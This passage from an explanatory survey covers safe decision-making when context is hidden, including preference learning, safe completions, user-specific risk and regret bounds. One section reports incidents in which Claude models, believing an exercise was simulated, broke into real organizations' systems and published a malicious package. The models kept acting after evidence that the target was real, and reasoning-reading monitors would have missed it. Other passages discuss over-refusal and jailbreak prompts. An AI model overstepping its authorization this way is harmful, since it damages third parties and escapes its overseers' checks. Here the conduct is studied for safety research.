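If designers can name the groups that matter, they can set a margin for each. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) does this for any finite list of groups, which may overlap, when the data are exchangeable. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) extends the guarantee to arbitrary sequences. It notes that the error rate in a group with $n$ cases can't reliably be closer to its target than about $1/\sqrt n$, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution. For example, with a 5% target, the error rate over 100 icy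 trips has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points from chance alone.

Both methods define groups by features that the learner observes, so a driver who can't see ice can't use "icy trips" as a group. The online guarantees in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) also require that group membership not depend on the prediction.

An observable substitute for the hidden condition helps only partly. Suppose the driver can read the roadside thermometer from the previous section, which reads below zero on 90% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones. A third of the trips with below-zero readings are icy, so a 5% crash limit for that group allows a crash rate of up to 15% on its icy trips. So few of the trips with warmer readings are icy that a 5% limit allows a crash on every icy one. Overall, the two limits allow crashes on up to 23.5% of icy trips,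 compared with 50% under a single average limit.

Engineers can do better if they record the road's condition during calibration, even if the car can't detect it later. They can calculate a separate margin for each condition and always use the widest. If the 95% margin for braking distance is 6 metres on dry roads and 40 on ice, the car adds 40 metres to its estimate on every trip. This gives at least 95% coverage in each recorded condition, but the guarantee doesn't extend to conditions missing from the calibration data. The car also brakes much earlier than necessary on dry roads.

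## Language models whose users' situation and intent are hidden

For an assistant such as ChatGPT, the hidden context is often who is asking and why, which the assistant can't check. Most healthy adults can tolerate a three-day fast, but it can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Instructions for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance could be used for a fireworks display or a bombing. If both kinds of user send the same message, the total variation distance between the contexts is zero, so the false admission and false refusal rates must add up to at least 1.

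Wording gives some evidence of intent, but users can choose their words. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of the pyrotechnics question to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. The same information would answer both, but o3 answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

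### How preference learning merges its raters

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach assistants which answers are better. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns scores that predict their choices. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

The raters' own circumstances and aims affect their choices, but the reward model usually sees only the question and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such missing influence hidden context. They analyze the standard Bradley-Terry model, in which answer $a$ with score $\hat u(a)$ beats answer $b$ with probability

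$$\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}}.$$

Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which raters choose $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a)=1/2$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank the answers in the same order as

$$BC(a)=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b),$$

where $A$ is the set of answers. This is the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. The reason is that, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had:

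$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b).$$

An answer that wins more often therefore needs a higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters judge answers by helpfulness and 40% by safety. They compare a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal. The helpfulness raters rank them in that order. The safety raters put the general answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

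| Answer | Beats full | Beats general | Beats refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| General | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The general answer gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer the full one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here the result happens to favor safety, but it depends on which answers the raters compare. No rater ranks the refusal first, but without it the full answer would win by 0.55 to 0.45.

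Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the helpfulness raters falsely say they prefer the refusal to the general answer, the general answer's count falls to 0.43. The full answer, which they wanted, then wins with 0.57.

A more serious problem for safety is that comparisons don't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and lose one unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant gains 3.2 units on average, but raters prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the assistant learns to leave it out. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units, and then leaving it out would be better on average. No algorithm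 given only comparisons can tell these cases apart. On the icy road, drivers would vote nine to one for going fast even if every fast trip on ice ended in a crash.

The Borda count ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context adds independent variation with the same distribution to every answer's value. That condition is unlikely to hold for safety, because a user's situation affects the value of some answers much more than others.

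### Scores that reveal disagreement

*Distributional preference learning* (DPL), the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the scores for answer $a$ follow a bell curve with mean $m_a$ and standard deviation $\tau_a$. The model then predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2+\tau_b^2}}\right),$$

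where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that best predict the raters' choices.

Suppose a full answer's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a general answer's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The full answer has the higher average and scores higher in 69% of comparisons. A cautious developer can instead compare the scores that each answer falls below only 1% of the time. The general answer does better on this measure, with −0.2 against −2.7 for the full answer.

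Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied. The researchers also collected pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The DPL rows in the table come from a second version, which estimates a probability for each of a fixed list of scores.

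| Reward model | Ratings used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule roughly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful answers, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The improvement came from the caution, since DPL did worse than the standard model when it ranked answers by average score. The cautious rule helped less with the bell-curve version, reducing the rate to 20.3%. These figures are for reward models, not assistants trained with them.

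DPL also detected that the ratings mixed two aims. The answers explained 63% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness ratings alone and 53% when it was trained on harmlessness ratings alone, but only 41% when it was trained on both.

The Borda result is a theorem, but the evidence that DPL improves safety comes only from tests. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when its estimated distributions are accurate. The cautious rule treats disagreement as a sign of danger, so it can penalize an answer because some raters dislike its style. It can also miss a danger that no rater notices, just as SPiDR can miss physics that all its simulators omit.

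Disagreement can also be hard to interpret. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if all raters chose at random. Anonymous comparisons of two answers can't distinguish these cases, but full rankings can, because the divided raters would produce only two of the six possible orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines another possibility, that raters have no preference but are forced to choose.

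Other work estimates each person's preferences separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic reward functions from many raters and represents each person by weights on those functions. Like the function encoder in Kwon and colleagues' shield, it adapts to a new case by fitting only the weights, which requires very few comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few examples. *AllotNet* (2026), which models decisions about humanitarian aid, combines several sets of values according to recorded features of the case.

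Adapting to a user's preferences doesn't make an answer safe, however, because someone who wants to cause harm prefers answers that help them do it. A safety rule may have to be based on what people agree about. If every rater ranks one answer above another, the Borda count also ranks it higher, because it does at least as well as the other against any third answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the Borda theorem to learn safety preferences that a crowd shares.

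### Judging the answer instead of the intent

Instead of guessing why someone is asking, an assistant can give an answer that would do little harm whoever received it, much as a driver can choose a speed that is safe on every road. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this and called the results *safe completions*. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it receives the reward

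$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Constructive alternatives count as helpful, so a good refusal can still earn a reward.

For illicit activity, the policy's test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A general account of well-known methods of car theft is acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. The user's stated intent also matters, so the model should refuse to give even general information to someone who announces a plan to hurt people.

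The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five people judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
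| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

A larger test used automated graders to score responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones.

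The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Part of the measured gain in helpfulness comes from the grading rules, which give a bare refusal the lowest mark and reward the alternatives that models learn to offer through safe-completion training. But the human judges, who chose freely between the answers, also found safe completions more helpful.

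The method has no formal guarantee, and its reward doesn't strictly limit safety violations. Suppose a general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety because of a minor violation. The full answer gets a reward of 0.7 and the general one gets 0.6, so training favors the answer with the violation. The average result can also be good even when the model fails often on a rare kind of request.

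A model can also refuse the same requests as before but make its refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Asking the user

The same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another, as with the fasting plan, so judging the answer alone is not enough. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) evaluates language models on this kind of user-specific safety. An assistant could warn everyone, refuse everyone, or ask users about their situation.

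Asking the user a question can reveal a hidden risk, as a brake test does. Suppose 10% of the people who request a fasting plan take insulin. When the assistant asks about insulin, 95% of the insulin users say they take it, and everyone else says no. If the assistant gives the plan only to those who say no, 5% of insulin users still receive it (the false admission rate), and nobody else is refused (a false refusal rate of zero). Without the question, the assistant would have to give the plan to all the insulin users or withhold some help from everyone.

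The number of questions the assistant must ask depends on the kind of guarantee. Suppose the plan is also dangerous for another 3% of users who have had an eating disorder and 2% who are pregnant, and that everyone answers truthfully. If the assistant asks only about insulin, it gives a dangerous plan to 5% of all users, which meets an average limit of 5%. But it still gives the plan to every pregnant user who asks for it. A per-context limit requires the assistant to ask about all three conditions.

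Asking users questions helps most when they benefit from answering honestly. Someone who intends harm can give the same answers as a legitimate user, in which case asking more questions won't distinguish them. Some people may also hide a condition that puts them at risk.

An assistant with a memory may already have some facts about the user's situation. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to infer a user's background, health and emotional state from the request and earlier chats. The system then sets safety criteria for that user and checks the agent's work against them at several points. Errors in the inferred profile can carry over into the criteria.

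Personal information can also mislead a model. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful requests along with memories of earlier conversations. In some tests the memories contain harmless chats about a theme in the user's life, and in others the request is worded to fit the user's background. The paper warns that such context can make a model treat a harmful request as legitimate. For example, a long history of chats about gardening might make a question about poisons look innocent even when the user intends harm.

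### Models mistaken about their setting

An AI agent can also be wrong about where it is acting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An attack that is harmless in a simulation is harmful on the real internet, so whether the environment was real was a hidden context. The report concluded that in most cases the models had acted on a false belief about this.

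In September, Anthropic revised that conclusion after a closer analysis. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its steps. The main obstacle was therefore biased reasoning rather than a lack of information.

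Correcting the model's stated belief was not enough to change its behavior. The researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model then said its target might be real, but it still took the harmful action in about 45%. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

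The other two models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped when it realized its error, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

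A monitor that relies on a model's account of its surroundings can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behavior in tests.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of simulated replications, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

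Isolating an exercise from the internet rules out the dangerous context in advance, and Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the three incidents in the July report. But developers have to verify that the isolation works. The incidents began in April, and neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection until July.

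## What caution costs and what buys it back

A driver who goes slowly on every road never crashes, but loses reward on every dry day. The *cost of caution* is the reward a learner could earn if it knew the context, minus the reward of the best policy that is safe without that knowledge:

$$\sum_c p(c)\,V^\star_c\;-\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}}\ \sum_c p(c)\,V_c(\pi).$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$, and $V^\star_c$ is the highest reward of any policy that is safe in $c$. $V_c(\pi)$ is the reward of policy $\pi$ in that context after any deduction for tests, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ contains the policies that meet the safety limit in every context. The loss from caution therefore includes both the reward given up by acting conservatively and the deduction for tests that identify the context.

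### The cost on the icy road

Suppose the driver may go fast on at most 5% of icy trips, and each brake test reduces the reward by 0.5. As before, ice occurs on 10% of trips, a fast trip earns a reward of 10, and a slow one earns 4. The calculation excludes any losses from crashes.

A driver who knows the road's condition drives fast on dry roads and slowly on ice, and earns $0.9\times10+0.1\times4=9.4$ on average. Always driving slowly earns 4, so its cost of caution is 5.4.

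With one test, the brakes "grip" on 20% of icy trips, four times the limit. The driver can therefore act on only a random quarter of "grip" readings. That means going fast on 23.75% of dry trips and 5% of icy ones, and each fast trip adds 6 to the slow reward:

$$4+6\,(0.9\times0.2375+0.1\times0.05)-0.5=4.81 .$$

With two tests, the driver goes fast only if the brakes grip both times, which happens on 90.25% of dry trips and 4% of icy ones:

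$$4+6\,(0.9\times0.9025+0.1\times0.04)-2\times0.5=7.90 .$$

| Policy | Reward | Cost of caution | Lost by going slowly on dry roads | Spent on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road condition known | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always slow | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| One test | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Two tests | 7.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Two refinements change these figures slightly. A driver without a test could go fast on a random 5% of trips, which also meets the limit and earns a reward of 4.3. A driver with two tests can skip the second if the first shows no grip, which raises the reward to 7.96.

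Always driving fast earns 10, which looks good if we leave out the loss from crashes. If the loss per crash is more than about 55 units, the policy with two tests earns more on average than always driving fast. Always driving slowly earns more on average than either only if the loss per crash is more than about 2,400 units.

### The price of a test and the frequency of ice

A driver who decides the number of tests in advance does best with two if the penalty per test is between about 0.22 and 2.3. Below that range, four tests are better, with the driver going fast if at least three give a "grip" reading. Above it, not testing is better. One test is never the best choice, because two are better at any penalty below 3.6 and not testing is better at any penalty above about 1.

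Tests also reduce the reward per stretch by less if the context lasts longer. If the road stays in the same condition for ten stretches, two tests at the start subtract only 0.1 per stretch, and the reward per stretch rises to 8.8. Four tests would raise it to 9.1.

If ice occurs with probability $p$, the cost of caution is $6(1-p)$ for a driver who always goes slowly and $1.585-0.825p$ for one who uses two tests. These costs are 3.0 and 1.2 when ice occurs on half of all trips, and 5.9 and 1.6 when it occurs on 1% of them. Caution has a higher cost when the danger is rare because the driver takes precautions on more harmless trips.

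### The price of never exceeding a limit

The driver in these calculations knows how dangerous ice is and how reliable the test is. A learner that has to find out such facts without ever exceeding the limit loses additional reward while it learns. Theorists measure this loss as *regret*, the total shortfall from the best safe policy.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study one-step decisions repeated over $T$ rounds. Each action is a list of $n$ numbers, and its average reward and average cost are unknown weighted sums of those numbers, both between 0 and 1. In every round, the average cost of the chosen action must be at most $\tau$. The learner starts with one known safe action, which has reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

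$$\max\left(\frac{n\sqrt T}{8e^2},\ \frac{1-r_0}{21\,(\tau-c_0)^2}\right),$$

provided that $T$ is large enough. Learners without a safety limit also face a regret that grows as $n\sqrt T$, but the second term comes from the limit. It depends on the *safety gap* $\tau-c_0$, which is how far the known action stays below the limit.

Suppose the limit is a 5% crash rate, slow driving never causes a crash, and slow driving earns a reward of 0.4 compared with 1 for fast driving. The second term is then 11.4. If slow driving caused a crash on 4% of trips, the gap between its crash rate and the limit would shrink from 0.05 to 0.01, and the second term would rise to 286.

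A rough argument explains the square in the formula. When the gap is small, the learner can take only a small step from the safe action toward an untried one. Halving the step halves the resulting change in cost, so the learner needs four times as many rounds to detect it.

For a fixed gap, the second term is a one-time loss that matters less as the run gets longer. But if the gap is about $4.7/\sqrt T$, the term equals $(1-r_0)\,T/457$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The worst-case average shortfall then never shrinks to zero, and in this sense learning is impossible. However, the proven shortfall is only about 0.2% of $1-r_0$ per round.

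Pacchiano and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is of order $\big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\big)\,n\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It considers only actions that would be safe even at their highest plausible cost, and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. It is still an open question whether the square in the lower bound is the best possible.

In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, proved a lower bound for tasks with many steps. The learner runs $T$ episodes and must keep its expected cost within the limit in every one. It starts with a fallback policy known to stay below the limit by a margin $d$. The largest margin that any policy could achieve is $\rho$, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose an algorithm keeps within the limit in all episodes with probability at least 15/16,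 whatever the problem. Then there is a problem on which, with probability at least 5/8, its regret $R_T$ satisfies

$$R_T\ \ge\ k\left(\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}\right),$$

where $k$ is a fixed positive constant. The theorem covers margins $0<d\le\rho\le 1/8$ and runs of at least $1/(d\rho)$ episodes.

The first term comes from a high-reward action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt T$ above it. The learner can't reliably tell the two cases apart in $T$ episodes. To be safe in both, it must choose less rewarding actions with probability of order $1/(\rho\sqrt T)$ in each episode, which adds up to regret of order $\sqrt T/\rho$.

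The second term arises when the learner has two attractive actions, one safe and one unsafe, and doesn't know which is which. A policy that is safe in both cases can choose them with total probability at most of order $d/\rho$. Each try provides information of order $\rho^2$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so each episode provides only about $d\rho$. The learner therefore has to rely mainly on its fallback for about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, which is on the order of 1,000 when $d=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1$.

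### What carries over to hidden contexts

Neither lower bound is specifically about hidden contexts. Despite its title, the paper by Pacchiano and colleagues uses "context" to mean the set of available actions, which the learner sees. Both papers limit average costs, so if ice came and went at random from trip to trip, fast driving would count as an action with a 4% crash rate, which a 5% limit allows.

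The bounds do apply to a context that never changes. The unknown costs then act as the hidden context, and the learner must be safe whatever they are. Regret, much like the cost of caution, compares the learner with a policy chosen by someone who knows those costs. If the context changes, the learner may incur the starting cost again. In the hardest cases, if contexts last for much less than $1/(d\rho)$ episodes, the learner would do little better than its fallback.

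Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, prove a lower bound that does concern hidden contexts, but without a safety limit. One of $M$ contexts applies in each of $K$ episodes, and the learner finds out which only afterward. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a variance in total reward of order $\mathcal V$, the regret in the worst case is at least of order

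$$\sqrt{\mathcal V\,M\,S\,A\,K}.$$

Quadrupling the number of contexts therefore doubles the bound. But Zhou and colleagues compare the learner with a policy that can't see the context either, so their regret measures only what the learner loses while learning to act without seeing the context. It doesn't include the value of knowing the context.

### Why better information permits more actions

Let $A(c)$ be the set of actions that are safe in context $c$, and let $C$ be the set of contexts that the evidence hasn't ruled out. A cautious learner may take any action in

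$$\bigcap_{c\in C}A(c),$$

the actions that are safe in every remaining context. Ruling out a context can only enlarge this set. The guarantee stays the same: if the true context is in $C$, every permitted action is safe. If $C$ contains the true context with probability at least 95%, a permitted action is unsafe with probability at most 5%, however many actions the learner may choose from.

Suppose a car must be able to stop within 50 metres. If the friction coefficient could be as low as 0.1, the highest safe speed is 9.9 metres per second. If a test shows that the coefficient is at least 0.3, the car can travel at 17.2 metres per second and still stop in time.

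The argument fails if the estimate is overconfident. Suppose the driver concludes that friction is at least 0.4 when it is really 0.3. The driver then calculates a safe speed of 19.8 metres per second, but at that speed the car needs 67 metres to stop. It would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at 9.9 metres per second.

A larger safety margin may not be the best remedy for overconfidence. In Hu's simulated encounters with a person crossing the road, raising the minimum filter value from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified safety rate to 98.7%, but refusing situations in which inference was likely to fail increased it to 99.21%. For the same certified safety, the larger-margin method also refused many more situations.

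Repeating a test until it gives the desired answer also creates false confidence. A driver who tests up to five times and goes fast after the first "grip" reading will go fast on $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, of icy trips. Wan and colleagues describe the same problem in gates that check proposed actions one at a time. If the gate wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a controller that submits 50 unsafe proposals has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. To prevent this, the designer must limit the probability that the set of permitted actions contains any unsafe action.

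### Applying caution where the model is uncertain

Training can also make a learner more cautious than it needs to be. Many safe learning algorithms use a *safety critic*, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. Critics often underestimate costs, so some methods bias all of the critic's predictions upward. This can make the predictions for safe and dangerous actions too similar, which gives the policy little information about how to become safer.

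Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, introduce a critic that adds most of this bias where it is uncertain. For each training example, they estimate how strongly a small change in the example would alter the critic, and call the result $u$. They then multiply the bias by

$$\log(1+u)\times\begin{cases}2&\text{if the predicted cost is above average,}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

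The method also corrects the critic's most uncertain predictions using nearby examples where its predictions are less uncertain. The table shows average rewards and costs on six simulated tasks.

| Task (cost threshold) | No critic: reward / cost | Uniform bias: reward / cost | Uncertainty-aware: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal 1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| Car, goal 2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
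| Car, button 1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car, button 2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Compared with uniform bias, the new critic had lower costs in five tasks and higher rewards in four, though many of the differences are small relative to the variation between results. Its average cost was below the threshold in only two tasks. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations, which roughly matches the cost reductions in the two button tasks compared with no critic. The policy uses the critic's cost gradient to learn how to reduce cost. In the second goal task, the error in this gradient was 83% lower than for an ordinary safety critic.

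Bethell and colleagues leave partial observability to future work, so their method doesn't yet address hidden contexts. Their uncertainty score is high where training data are scarce, so a critic trained on many unlabeled dry and icy trips would have the same weakness as a shield built from those trips.

Caution can also improve performance. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) simulated a robot placing a box in a slot with 8.75 millimetres of clearance on each side. The initial error in the slot's position had a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. The controller simulated each plan for 16 possible slots and penalized plans whose worst outcomes were unsafe on average. It averaged the worst eight outcomes at the lowest level of caution and used only the worst one at the highest.

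The least cautious controller placed the box in 6 of 11 trials and hit something in 3. The most cautious one placed it in 9 of 11 and hit nothing. In this task, a collision could prevent placement, so avoiding collisions could also help the robot finish. But the evidence is weak, because if the two controllers were equally good, a difference in success at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

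### Comparing the ways to reduce the cost

The table gives one example of each remedy on the icy road, with ice on 10% of days and one trip planned per day. Unless stated otherwise, fast driving is limited to 5% of icy trips and each test or reading carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Remedy | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| More tests | Two brake tests | 7.9 |
| Better sensor | One reading, "grip" on 99% of dry roads and 5% of icy ones | 8.9 |
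| Fewer contexts | The road closes on every icy day and one dry day in nine | 8.0 |
| Larger risk budget | One brake test, fast on up to 20% of icy trips | 8.8 |
| Better fallback | Two brake tests, with a safe speed that earns 6 instead of 4 | 8.3 |

A better sensor reduces both kinds of error at once. With touch sensing, for example, a robot poured from an empty bottle far more often without spilling more often from a full one. A perfect sensor would be worth up to 1.5 more per trip than two brake tests. Tests use existing equipment but take time, and running one before every experiment doubled the duration of Baumann and Schön's simulated experiments. Closing the road needs no sensor in the car, but the operator has to recognize icy days.

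The value of a risk budget depends on how much the learner already knows. Permitting fast driving on one more percentage point of icy trips adds 0.26 to the reward with one brake test, but only about 0.02 with two. A designer under pressure to relax a limit may therefore gain more from a second measurement than from relaxing it.

Small risks also accumulate. Enwerem and colleagues show that if each of $T$ plans is safe with probability at least $\beta$, all of them are safe with probability at least $1-T(1-\beta)$. At $\beta=0.95$, this bound reaches zero after 20 plans, which is one second of operation for their robot.

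Accepting some violations can remove the need for a known safe policy. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, give an algorithm that assumes only that a safe policy exists. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total amount by which the algorithm exceeds the safety limit is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, plus a term that hardly grows with $K$. In a long run, quadrupling the number of episodes therefore about doubles the total excess. The paper also shows that a safety limit can make learning easier if it rules out the routes whose outcomes depend most on chance, because the learner then has less noise to average out.

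A better fallback raises the reward whenever the learner is unsure, and a safer one also lets it explore more. Let $\alpha$ be the limit on expected cost, $\beta$ the known cost of the fallback, and $w$ an upper bound on the cost of a new policy. The learner can use the new policy in a random share

$$\frac{\alpha-\beta}{w-\beta}$$

of episodes and still meet the limit on average. For fast driving under a 5% limit, this gives the one in eight calculated earlier if the fallback never crashes, but only one in 36 if it crashes 4% of the time.

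Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, uses this rule to find a safer fallback before optimizing reward. It stops searching once it has a policy whose margin is at least half the largest possible, which takes on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. Its regret matches their lower bound in its dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.1$ and a million episodes, $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ is 11,000. For a learner that keeps its original fallback, the corresponding term is $\sqrt T/d$, which is 100,000.

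The limit in MA-OPS applies to expected cost, which also averages over the random choice between the two policies. If only some trips are icy, a driver would therefore have to calculate $w$ from the crash rate on ice, not the average rate, to get the same protection on those trips.
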